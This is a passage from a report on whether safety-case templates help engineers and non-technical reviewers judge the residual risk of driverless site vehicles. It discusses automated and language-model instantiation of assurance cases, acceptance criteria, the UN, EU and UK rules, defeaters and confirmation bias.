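The ratings need careful interpretation. All four averages are consistent with seven answers (27/7, 26/7 and 22/7), which suggests that two of the nine did not return the survey. If so, the difference between 3.86 and 3.71 is equivalent to one person changing their rating by one point.

The interviews are more informative. One analyst said that writing down an argument had made him notice assumptions and ask whether there was evidence for them, which is what a template's prompts are meant to achieve. Participants also described seven kinds of challenge and rated the difficulty of navigating a large case as the most important. Two of the others bear directly on templates. Participants said that the notation was easy to read but building a convincing argument took special skill, and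 that industry secrecy made good examples hard to find. Some also thought safety cases were too flexible because a manufacturer could overlook or omit an awkward subject.

Both complaints are reasons to give engineers more structure. One analyst said he had benefited a lot from patterns, and four participants wanted the industry to share more examples, patterns and guidelines. But Cheng and colleagues asked about safety cases in general, so these answers suggest demand for templates without testing whether templates help. The people who accepted the invitation to discuss safety cases may also think better of them than the 36 who did not accept.

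### Filling in patterns from data tables

Much of instantiating a pattern is copying. An engineer takes the name of a requirement from one document and the number of a test report from another, and types both into a diagram. Denney and Pai automated this in AdvoCATE, a program developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each column of a data table corresponds to an element of the pattern, and each row describes a path through the argument. The program reads the rows, creates the claims and evidence, adds the fixed wording between them, and attaches each new branch in the right place.

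For the site, part of a much simplified table might look like this:

| Requirement | Verification method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an adult at 7.5 metres in daylight | Field trial | Report 12 |
| Detect an adult at 7.5 metres at dusk | Field trial | |
| Stop within 5 metres of braking | Braking trial | Report 15 |

Denney and Pai outline a proof that a complete table, with a suitable pattern, produces a correctly formed argument. The proof covers only the argument's form, so the diagram will look just as good even if Report 12 describes a different sensor.

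The blank cell is a greater problem for guidance. In the 2015 version, the program created only the elements that had values in the table. The diagram would show the dusk requirement and its field trial, but no empty space for the missing report. If nobody had entered a row for dusk, it would not appear in the diagram at all. Denney and Pai mention that the program could instead keep elements without values and mark them as unfinished. This would guide engineers better, because they would see what they still had to find.

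Yamamoto and colleagues measured how much time this sort of automation can save. Their tool takes a description of a system's parts and the connections between them, and generates claims about each part, each connection and the associated risks. They tested it on a diagram of the tool itself, which produced a case with 218 claims and 165 items of evidence. The case took 275 minutes to build by hand and 47 minutes with the tool, including 28 minutes to prepare the input. They acknowledge that one model is a narrow basis for conclusions. The times also don't measure the quality of either argument.

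### Filling in patterns with language models

Language models can work from ordinary documents, so no one has to prepare a data table first. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, gave patterns to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and compared the results with cases written by people. Using eight combinations of instructions and background information, they generated 320 cases for four systems: ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions; BlueROV2, an underwater robot; GPCA, a pump for painkillers; and a program called IM Software.

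Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores are out of date, but one comparison is still useful. The table shows how similar in meaning GPT-4o's cases were to the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In both columns, the model had the pattern and one worked example. In the first column, it also had facts about the system, such as test results.

| System | With facts about the system | Without them |
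|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPCA | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| IM Software | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The facts made a large difference for the painkiller pump but almost none for ACAS Xu. The model's training data may have covered ACAS Xu, or the pattern's fixed wording may have accounted for most of the score. Either way, a case can closely resemble an expert's even though its author has seen none of the project's test results.

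The models also did poorly when a pattern called for "one or more" branches. In one comparison for the underwater robot, the human case had 24 elements, GPT-4o's had 42 and GPT-4 Turbo's had 18. The models sometimes left in the marks that mean "still to be filled in", so a reader could not tell whether the case was finished. A more capable model would probably remove the marks, but it would still need a list of hazards to determine how many branches the argument required. Odu and colleagues recommended that people and models share the work. Odu (2024) reached the same view in a thesis of the same title, after building a safety case for part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software by hand and then trying a language model on the same task. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) also calls it crucial to keep a human in the loop when reviewing finished cases.

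More recent work has turned to finding the evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that starts from a legal requirement and a short product description, repeatedly searches a company's documents and writes a case in CAE form. They used it on a wildfire-monitoring product that must comply with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, so the cases concern security rather than safety. The agent produced 70 cases for seven requirements, and 307 of the 356 items of evidence in them referred to a source in the company's files.

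Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 items as signs of gaps in the documentation. This is a useful way to handle missing evidence, which might otherwise be left out of the diagram. But an item without a source could also mean that the agent missed a document or asked for evidence the case did not need, so someone has to check each one. They also make clear that the 307 references make the evidence traceable but do not establish that it is correct. An engineer still has to open each document and decide whether it supports the claim.

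### Does a template turn safety work into form-filling?

Critics of templates worry that engineers will treat completing the form as the whole job. Engineers would enter names and report numbers, assessors would check that no space is empty, and nobody would ask whether the form suits the vehicle. The results with language models give this worry some support, because if a program can write a convincing-looking case without the project's test results, an engineer working to a deadline can do the same.

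Denney and Pai reply that automatic instantiation frees safety engineers and certifiers for harder work, such as choosing suitable patterns, deciding what evidence the claims need, and looking for flaws in a short general argument instead of a long finished one. In the one trial by Yamamoto and colleagues, the tool saved nearly four hours, but nobody measured how the engineers used that time. A manager could cut those hours from the budget instead of leaving them for the harder work.

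The York studies support the reply better, because in both the patterns led engineers to a specific problem. Engineers without a template also don't necessarily think harder. The students with the water heater could write whatever they liked, and many forgot the countermeasures.

Whether a template makes engineers think depends largely on what goes into its blanks. An engineer can fill in "Sensor version: __" by copying, so a program should do it instead. But to answer "Describe how the software could contribute to a collision with a visitor", somebody has to study the software, as the Wildcat researchers discovered. The objection that templates replace thinking is right about templates made up mostly of the first kind of blank, but much weaker against those built around the second, provided that an assessor reads the answers.

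### Signs that a template guides or constrains

A reviewer can look for the difference in a team's drafts and in the decisions that followed from them.

| Where to look | The template is guiding | The template is constraining |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | It lists open questions and who will answer them | Every space is full |
| Choices | The team gives a reason for the option it took | The team takes the first option every time |
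| Parts that do not fit | The team has changed or removed claims and explained why | The team has added filler to complete the section |
| Missing evidence | The gap is marked in the diagram | The branch has vanished, or an unrelated report fills the space |
| Cases for two different sites | The claims differ where the sites differ | Only the names and numbers differ |
| The vehicle and its rules | Some design changes or speed limits came from work on the case | Nothing changed because of the case |

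None of these signs is conclusive. A first draft may be complete because the team already knew its vehicle well, and two similar sites may need nearly identical cases. A reviewer can learn more by asking the engineer who wrote a claim what finding would prove it wrong. For the sensor claim, a good answer might be repeated failures to detect visitors in dark coats at dusk. An engineer who can offer only the number of the trial report has probably copied the claim.

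## Can a non-technical reviewer see the remaining risk?

The duty holder at the site has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. To do that, they need to know how often the vehicles may hurt somebody, how badly, and how far to trust those estimates. A template has to ask for this information separately, because a diagram of claims can be complete and correct without containing any of it. Otherwise, an engineer can answer every prompt carefully and still produce a document that only other engineers can use.

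### Who the reviewers are

Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) is a guide for people who review safety cases for trials of self-driving vehicles in Britain. Engineers from HORIBA MIRA, TRL and WMG wrote it for Zenzic, which coordinates the country's test facilities. They list insurers, highway authorities, landowners and the test facilities among the possible reviewers, and expect that a reviewer may well not be an expert in the technology. The duty holder, the approval official and the public also read safety cases, so there are at least five kinds of reader, with different decisions to make.

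| Reader | Decision | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Whether to take legal responsibility for the residual risk | How likely injuries are, and what else could reduce them |
| Approval official | Whether the vehicle meets the legal standard | How the developer interpreted the standard and measured the vehicle against it |
| Insurer | Whether to cover the fleet, and at what price | How many claims to expect, and how bad the worst could be |
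| Landowner or road authority | Whether to let the vehicles in, and where | Which places and conditions the case covers |
| Worker, visitor or resident | Whether to go near the vehicles, or to object to them | What the vehicles may fail to notice |

Zenzic's reviewers check only that the documents cover the main areas, deal with the main risks and include the right processes. They then "accept" the trial but do not approve or certify it, and the organisation running the trial remains responsible for whether the case is complete and accurate. A duty holder cannot be as detached from the risk, because accepting it is their entire role.

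Reviewers without technical training can also contribute facts that the engineers lack. Zenzic suggests that they tell the trial team about school hours, bus routes, roadworks and accident blackspots. A security guard at the site may know that visitors gather beside one loading bay to take photographs, which is more useful for assessing the sensor claim than another week of trials elsewhere.

The guide covers research trials, where the main protection is usually a safety driver who can take over. A reviewer can judge that arrangement without understanding neural networks. When nobody in the vehicle can take over, the safety case depends much more on the system, and Zenzic expects the reviewer to need specialist help. The site's 20 vehicles have no driver at all, so their duty holder should have an independent adviser who can read the sensor's test reports. The adviser can check the figures,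 but the duty holder still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

### What counts as safe enough

"Acceptably safe" means little until somebody chooses an acceptance criterion, the standard against which the reviewer judges the residual risk. Four criteria come up repeatedly:

- ALARP: no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk remains.
- Absence of unreasonable risk: the risk stays below a level that a law or standard defines as unreasonable.
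- Positive risk balance: the vehicles cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace.
- Careful human driver: the vehicles are at least as safe as a competent driver who is paying attention.

These can give different answers about the same vehicle. Suppose ordinary drivers doing the same work on the site would injure four people in ten years, careful drivers would injure two, and the developer forecasts three injuries for the driverless vehicles. Suppose also that lowering the top speed from 5 to 3 metres per second would prevent one of those three injuries and add only a few minutes to each trip. With the braking figures used earlier, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 7.5 metres to 3.3.

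| Criterion | Comparison | Result at 5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Three injuries against four for ordinary drivers | Met |
| Careful human driver | Three injuries against two for careful drivers | Not met |
| ALARP | A cheap measure would prevent one more injury | Not met |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on the definition | Met if the baseline is ordinary driving, not met if it is careful driving |

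At the lower speed, the forecast falls to two injuries, and the vehicles meet all four criteria if no other cheap measure remains. A duty holder who reads only that the vehicles are "acceptably safe" cannot tell which row of the table the developer meant, or know that the slower option existed.

A total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. The four people injured by ordinary drivers might all be trained staff, and the three injured by the driverless vehicles might all be visitors. The risk balance would still be positive, but the visitors would be worse off without having been consulted.

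### What the current rules require

The June 2026 vote on the United Nations' rules for driverless vehicles did not finish the legal process. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) that countries voted on identical rules under two agreements. The 1958 agreement lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to that agreement's members on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China but does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

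Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they must do this through a safety case, which the relevant authority can review. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft contains no single numerical threshold, so somebody has to decide what a careful driver would achieve. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which the manufacturer would explain how it worked this out. It could use a reference driver or a set of behaviours. An official would then have to check the manufacturer's standard as well as its measurements.

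The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is already in force, uses a different baseline. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, and does not require the manual driver to be careful. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where such information exists. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify doing so.

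Parts of the EU regulation are much easier for a non-specialist to follow than that definition. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before the impact. A non-specialist can see the remaining risk from the second rule, since a person who steps out from behind a parked van may still be hit, though at a lower speed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added stricter rules for automated valet parking, where the vehicle must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its direction of travel. It left the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged.

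Great Britain combines two of the criteria. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government published draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, according to its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers, reports that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

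The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather and taking particular care around people at most risk. One of them, that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, also addresses the problem of the injured visitors. The government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, accident records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise the vehicle.

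These are good reasons not to rely on a number alone, but judging a vehicle by its behaviour also has a weakness. A vehicle that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would complete a test drive with 100 pedestrians without a miss about nine times out of ten. An examiner would see careful driving and learn almost nothing about the failure rate. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

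American regulators are putting more weight on tests. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the agency's plans in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA wants to identify the "behavioral competencies" that a driverless vehicle needs and test for them, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle complies. Morrison hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The plans he outlined do not centre on a safety case, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper that NHTSA submitted for a UN working session in October 2026 lists "Safety Case" as a potential chapter. The United States also said in January that it would publish the draft UN rules for public comment, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

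A pass or fail result is easier for a non-technical reader to understand than a safety case. But it covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and it doesn't show what was left untested.

### Turning a failure rate into a number of people

A sensor that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 misses about one person a day across the site's fleet before the guard acts, or about 365 in a year of daily operation. Yet that miss rate sounds close to perfect. An engineer responsible for one vehicle would see a miss only about every 20 days and might reasonably think misses are rare.

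The calculation multiplies the failure rate by the number of chances to fail. A template should require both numbers, because the failure rate alone is no use to a duty holder. It should also require the result to cover the whole fleet over a period for which the duty holder is responsible.

The EU's indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours, so the expected number of deaths depends on how many vehicles are running. If each of the site's 20 vehicles runs for ten hours every day, the fleet accumulates 73,000 hours a year, which means about one death every 137 years. A first year without a death would give the duty holder almost no evidence of whether the vehicles meet the figure. The Straits Times quotes an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. If they also ran for ten hours a day and killed people at the same rate, about 1,100 people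 would die each year. A site manager might accept the EU's rate without much thought, but a transport minister would want to know how many deaths human drivers would have caused over the same hours.

Comparisons with human drivers also need translating. In *Automated vehicles*, the British government cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence of a positive risk balance for one operator on American roads. But the percentage doesn't show how many pedestrians were hurt, and an average can conceal a particular weakness. Claims Journal reported that Waymo later recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that it drew scrutiny because its vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school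 buses. A sentence about school buses would have told parents more about the risk to their children at a bus stop than the 92 per cent figure did.

### What a summary should add

A miss doesn't always lead to an injury, because the guard may stop the vehicle or the person may step aside. So the summary has to include what usually follows a miss and what the worst outcome would be. Zenzic's example incident scale puts a near miss that could have caused harm at the second of three levels, at which the organisation stops the trial and investigates. At one miss a day, if one in ten became a near miss of that kind, the fleet would stop about three times a month. A duty holder who has planned for continuous deliveries would want to know that before signing.

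The uncertainty matters as much as the estimate, and a team that reports only "1 in 1,000" conceals it. If the team recorded 10 misses in 10,000 trial encounters, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 18 misses in 10,000, or from one every two days to nearly two a day across the fleet. If it recorded a single miss in 1,000 encounters, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from one miss in 40 days to more than five a day.

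Those intervals also assume that the trials resemble the site and that misses happen independently. Bloomfield and colleagues make a related distinction in their templates between doubt that a statistical method can express and doubt about whether an assumption is true. A range can show only the first kind, so the second has to be described in words. For instance, if misses aren't independent, an average of one a day could mean none for 27 days and then 30 over three days of low winter sun. The duty holder could easily avoid those misses by keeping the vehicles in the garage when the sun is low, but only if somebody tells them about the pattern.

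The reader also needs to know who is exposed. About 900 of the daily encounters are with staff and 100 are with visitors. If the sensor misses one in 1,800 staff and one in 200 visitors, it still misses an average of one person a day, split evenly between the two groups. But a visitor is nine times as likely as a staff member to be missed in any one encounter.

Finally, a duty holder can attach conditions or change the decision later, so the summary should say what would justify doing so. For the site, all of this fits into one paragraph:

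> Twenty driverless vehicles will meet people on foot about 1,000 times a day. We expect the sensor to miss about one person a day, but it could miss anywhere from one every two days to nearly two a day. About half of the people it misses will be visitors, although visitors make up only a tenth of the encounters. A separate guard should stop the vehicle in most of these cases, but we have not tested it in low winter sun. A vehicle at full speed could seriously injure or kill someone. These figures hold only in dry weather and while the fence keeps children out. We recommend that you accept the risk for six months, provided the vehicles do not run when the sun is low. We also recommend stopping the vehicles and asking for a new assessment if our weekly check of the recordings finds more than 15 missed people.

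The threshold of 15 is about twice the expected weekly number, so chance alone would seldom trigger it if the estimate is right. An adviser can trace each sentence to a claim or a test report. The duty holder can object that six months is too long or that the risk to visitors is too high. The claim diagram alone doesn't give the duty holder anything this specific to dispute.

### Diagrams, prose and formal logic

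Supporters of diagrams hope they make an argument easier to follow. Zenzic includes an example in GSN in which four narrower claims support the claim that the trial is operationally safe: the route is appropriate, the team has assessed and reduced the risks, it has told the people affected, and the safety driver can intervene. Each is linked to a supporting document, such as a route assessment or a training record. Zenzic recommends this layout to help all readers connect the evidence with the conclusion, though it also accepts plain text. A landowner, for example, could see from the diagram if the route assessment was missing.

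Formal logic makes a safety case harder for non-technical reviewers to follow. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* uses the example of an aircraft's thrust reversers, which must stay off unless the aircraft is on the ground. In symbols, this might be written "¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en". The advantage of this notation is that a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from the statements, but many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors have never learned to read it.

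Graydon wanted to know whether the benefit outweighed that drawback. He searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety, security and similar arguments, found 72 candidates from their titles and abstracts, and selected 20 after reading the full texts. Some of the 20 claimed benefits for formalisation, but none supported those claims with substantial evidence, which is a poor record. The survey is some years old, and he may have missed some papers because he did all the selection himself and looked at only the first 60 results of very long searches. Missing some papers matters less, though, because he was looking for the kinds of proposal people had made.

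Graydon also showed what a computer would miss. Given that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, it will prove that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has changed its meaning. In an earlier review of three real safety arguments, other researchers had found 45 instances of faulty reasoning, including ambiguous language, missing evidence and reasons that did not support the claim. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fault they found was strictly a fault of form, the only kind a logic checker is sure to find. At the site, a checker would accept "the trials covered all pedestrians" as given, but a security guard with no training in logic might well ask whether anybody in the trials had crouched.

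That is a reason to keep the case readable by people outside engineering, who can also catch such mistakes. They may still miss some. In the review of the three safety arguments, each of the two reviewers overlooked some faults that the other found.

Graydon proposed an experiment in which volunteers with the backgrounds of real readers, such as managers and assessors, would read a formal or an informal version of the same argument. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed and comprehension across the two versions. Researchers could use the same design to compare diagrams with prose, or a full case with a one-page summary. For a template, the comprehension questions should be about the risk, such as how many people the sensor will miss in a week and which group is most exposed.

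There is some evidence from the public, but it concerns the legal standard, not the safety case. The British government commissioned six workshops in three places on the phrase "careful and competent". *Automated vehicles* reports that participants moderately supported the standard, and liked it more when they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. But they often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and thought people might need an explanation. They also tended to describe good driving by behaviour, not statistics or outcomes. This suggests that a summary should pair each frequency with a description, such as "it may not notice someone crouching behind a crate".

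Neither the workshops nor Graydon's survey measured whether a duty holder can find the residual risk in a finished safety case. The nine practitioners Cheng and colleagues interviewed called the notation easy to read, but all nine worked with safety cases professionally. Anyone who claims that a template communicates well to non-specialists should therefore have tested it with them.

### Safety cases for the public

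A trial on public roads affects people who never agreed to take part. Zenzic notes that both the British government's code of practice and the specification PAS 1881 recommend publishing a version of the safety case before such a trial. It should be a single short document in plain English, with any technical terms explained. According to Zenzic's guide, it is meant to educate the public about the trial and reassure them that the organisers have taken reasonable steps to make it safe.

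Educating the public and reassuring it can conflict. Zenzic's suggested contents for the public version include an overview of the trial and the vehicle, the test area, team roles, regulatory compliance, milestones, contact details and reassurance that the team can manage the trial safely. The list has no entry for the remaining risk or for the situations the vehicle handles badly. According to the guide, reviewers need not check the public version, since the trial's safety does not depend on it. The public version may therefore get the least scrutiny, even though it has the widest and least expert audience.

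The claim that safety does not depend on telling residents about the failure is also doubtful. If residents know that a vehicle may overlook a person who is crouching or carrying a ladder, they can stand up or keep away. A developer may have good reasons to withhold some information, such as details that would help somebody sabotage a vehicle, but those reasons do not apply to a failure that pedestrians could protect themselves from.

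Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU's approval process leaves uncertainties about how driverless vehicles will behave unresolved. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles reach the market, which in Eriksson's view makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. "Experiment" is a loaded word for a process that includes safety requirements, tests and monitoring. But a leaflet that presents approval as the end of that process would mislead readers about how much the developer still expects to learn on the road.

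Doubt can also disappear without anyone intending to deceive. At the site it might happen over four documents:

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trial report | The sensor missed 10 people in 10,000 encounters. We held no trials in low sun. |
| Safety case | The sensor detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in the conditions tested. |
| Summary for the duty holder | The sensor is 99.9 per cent reliable. |
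| Public leaflet | We have tested the vehicles thoroughly. |

Each author shortened the previous version a little, and each could defend the change as plain English. The first cut removed the mention of low sun, and the second removed any sign that conditions mattered, so a reader of the last version would not know to ask about them. Making everybody read the full case would not solve this, because readers can also miss a doubt that appears on page 90 of a long document. A template can instead require every figure in a summary to keep the range and conditions it had in the test report, and name someone outside the project team to compare the two.

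## Does the template lead to a sound argument for deployment?

A safety case is sound if its premises are true and are enough to establish its conclusion. A clear summary and a tidy diagram make any argument more persuasive, so they can convince a duty holder to accept an unsound one. A template helps mainly by making a team write down premises that it would otherwise leave unstated.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use two terms from logic for this. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Take this argument about the site:

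- The sensor reliably detects anyone who resembles the people in the trials.
- Everyone who walks on the site resembles the people in the trials.
- Therefore, the sensor reliably detects everyone who walks on the site.

The argument is valid, but it is unsound if the trials involved only upright staff in bright jackets, because visitors crouch and wear dark coats.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases, developed by Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International. Its rules require a single top claim, with everything connected to it and every branch ending in evidence, a stated assumption or a doubt that the team has openly accepted. A computer can check validity under these rules from the diagram, but people have to judge soundness. Adelard's templates follow the same method and share an author with it, so agreement between the two is not independent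 support for either.

### Why every step needs a side claim

A CAE argument uses five kinds of step, called blocks, and each kind can fail in a different way. Each step therefore needs its own side claim, which states the condition under which the step works.

| Block | Step on the site | Side claim | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divide safety around pedestrians into sensor, guard and stopping | The three parts cover every way of hitting a pedestrian, and no single cause disables two of them | Low sun blinds the sensor and the guard together |
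| Substitution | Let trials of one vehicle stand for all 20 | All 20 have the same camera, mounting and software | A mechanic has fitted a replacement camera lower down |
| Concretion | Define "in the vehicle's path" as a strip two metres wide | Nobody outside the strip can enter it before the vehicle has passed | A visitor steps in from the side |
| Calculation | Work out a detection distance of 7.5 metres | The braking figure holds on every surface the vehicles use | The grass is wet |
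| Evidence incorporation | Attach the trial report to the detection rate | The report describes the sensor now in use | The team has retrained the sensor since the trials |

These conditions can change the result considerably. If wet grass reduces the vehicle's deceleration from 2.5 to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 10.8 metres to stop instead of 7.5. A sensor that meets the stated requirement would then detect the person too late, even though the arithmetic is correct.

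A report offered as evidence usually establishes less than the team wants to claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby use two steps. The report first supports a claim about "something measured", such as 10 misses in 10,000 trial encounters. The second step links this to a claim about "something useful", such as reliable detection on the site. Most of the doubt is about the second step, and a single arrow from the report to the useful claim would hide that doubt.

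Bloomfield and colleagues add a claim that the evidence is trustworthy, which a team might support by showing that competent people produced the evidence and kept proper records. They admit that this could go on indefinitely, because the evidence of trustworthiness needs support too. Where the same reasons apply throughout a case, they suggest making trustworthiness a separate top-level claim, so that the team argues for it only once.

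Bloomfield and Rushby also insist that the sub-claims and the side claim together guarantee the claim above them. If they only "strongly suggest" it, either the reasoning is faulty or a sub-claim is missing. Some theorists of argument object that people do not reason like this about practical matters, and they coined the method's name, natural language deductivism, as a term of disapproval. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the name. They accept that the premises are only reasonable, never certain, and that the same is true of the conclusion.

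On the site, their rule moves the doubt to a side claim, that the people and conditions in service match those in the trials. Good trial results guarantee good results in service only if that claim is true. A reviewer can check it, for instance by comparing the proportion of visitors in the two settings. But a team could also satisfy the rule by writing "the sub-claims are sufficient" beside every step, which would make any argument valid without explaining anything. A template's side claims should therefore be worded so that a reviewer could find out if one is false.

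### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) uses a separate term, undermining defeaters, for doubts about the evidence itself.

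Suppose the claim is that the sensor detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians. A recording of 30 misses in one morning would rebut it. If the trials included no visitors, that would undercut it, because the sensor might detect visitors just as well but the trials provide no evidence that it does. If the person counting the misses was also steering a second vehicle, that would undermine the trial report. The distinction is useful because each kind of doubt calls for different work. The team would have to change the sensor or the claim in the first case, run wider trials in the second and recount the misses in the third.

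One of Adelard's tables of defeaters, the one for requirements, also lists possible solutions. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a counter-case, a deliberate attempt to refute the claim. They held two workshops, the first to look for defeaters in the requirements for autonomous systems and the second to examine the combination of sensor, guard and monitor. They used the results to revise the templates, for example by expanding the side claim in the monitor template that justifies how the guards work together.

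That revision is a good sign, because the doubts changed the argument instead of ending up in an appendix. But if the workshop participants overlooked a defeater, every team that relies on the published table may overlook it too. Blank rows help if an assessor expects the team to fill in some of them.

### An objection about daylight

Suppose the sensor claim for the site covers all working hours and depends on the trials with 10 misses in 10,000 encounters. A reviewer points out that all the trials took place in daylight, although the vehicles run into the evening. This objection is an undercutting defeater, because the sensor may work well at dusk but the trials provide no evidence that it does.

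The team can respond with new evidence or a narrower claim. It first runs 400 trial encounters at dusk, in which the sensor misses eight people, or 2 per cent. These results contradict the claim, so the team now has a rebutting defeater. If 50 of the 1,000 daily encounters happen at dusk, the sensor will miss about one person a day in those 50 and about one in the other 950, so the dusk encounters would roughly double the number of people missed.

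So the team narrows the claim to the light levels in the original trials. This is justified only if the vehicles stop when the light falls below those levels, so the guard claim has to cover light as well. The team first proposes a timetable that ends the day's work before sunset. Another reviewer points out that a timetable would not help in a shaded loading bay on a cloudy afternoon, so the team adds a light meter to the guard instead. It also has to recheck the stopping claim, because a dark vehicle stopped on a road at dusk is an obstacle for lorries.

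A doubt about one trial report has led the team to change three claims and add a part to the vehicle. The team should keep a record of the doubt, the changes and the failed dusk trials. If the final case contains only a successful claim about daylight, a manager who wants evening deliveries next winter may assume that nobody has tried the sensor at dusk, or that extending the hours is a formality.

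### The charge of confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to enter service. Leveson's well-known criticism of safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour.

The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, found that a shared assumption had "fatally undermined" the aircraft's safety case (quoted in Diemert et al., 2022, *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*). Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

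MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the inquiry found that the use of safety cases was itself a major contributor to the accident. The passage that Diemert and colleagues quote supports a narrower conclusion, that those involved thought they knew the answer before they began. That belief could have undermined a checklist or a test programme just as easily.

Not everybody accepts that safety cases make the bias worse. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes assessors who work the same way whether or not the rules require a safety case, and companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. It reports no systematic bias among them. It does report bias arising from a rule in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, that lets developers reuse software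 because of its past service and sets weak requirements for recording that service. This is one person's experience, but the example resembles the Nimrod, where a long service record also took the place of analysis.

Supporters of safety cases have conceded part of the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, written at the University of York, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice. It argues that a better process would help more than new notations or tools, and recommends looking for ways the system may be unsafe.

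Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects an argument's structure. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cites the experiment as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias, since an analyst using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

This description is cautious, and the result should be used cautiously too, because a notation could change the shape of an argument without leading anyone to approve an unsafe system. The experiment gives a team little reason to prefer one notation to the other, since Hobbs's explanation would also apply to CAE, which also starts from a positive claim. It gives a better reason to change the question the analyst has to answer.

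### Arguing that the system is unsafe

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University, proposes such a change, now known as eliminative argumentation. A team's confidence in a claim should depend on how many of the reasons to doubt it the team has eliminated, and on why the team eliminated them. Goodenough later defined confidence as the "absence of doubt". By this standard, another 10,000 trial encounters in daylight would add nothing to the team's confidence about dusk.

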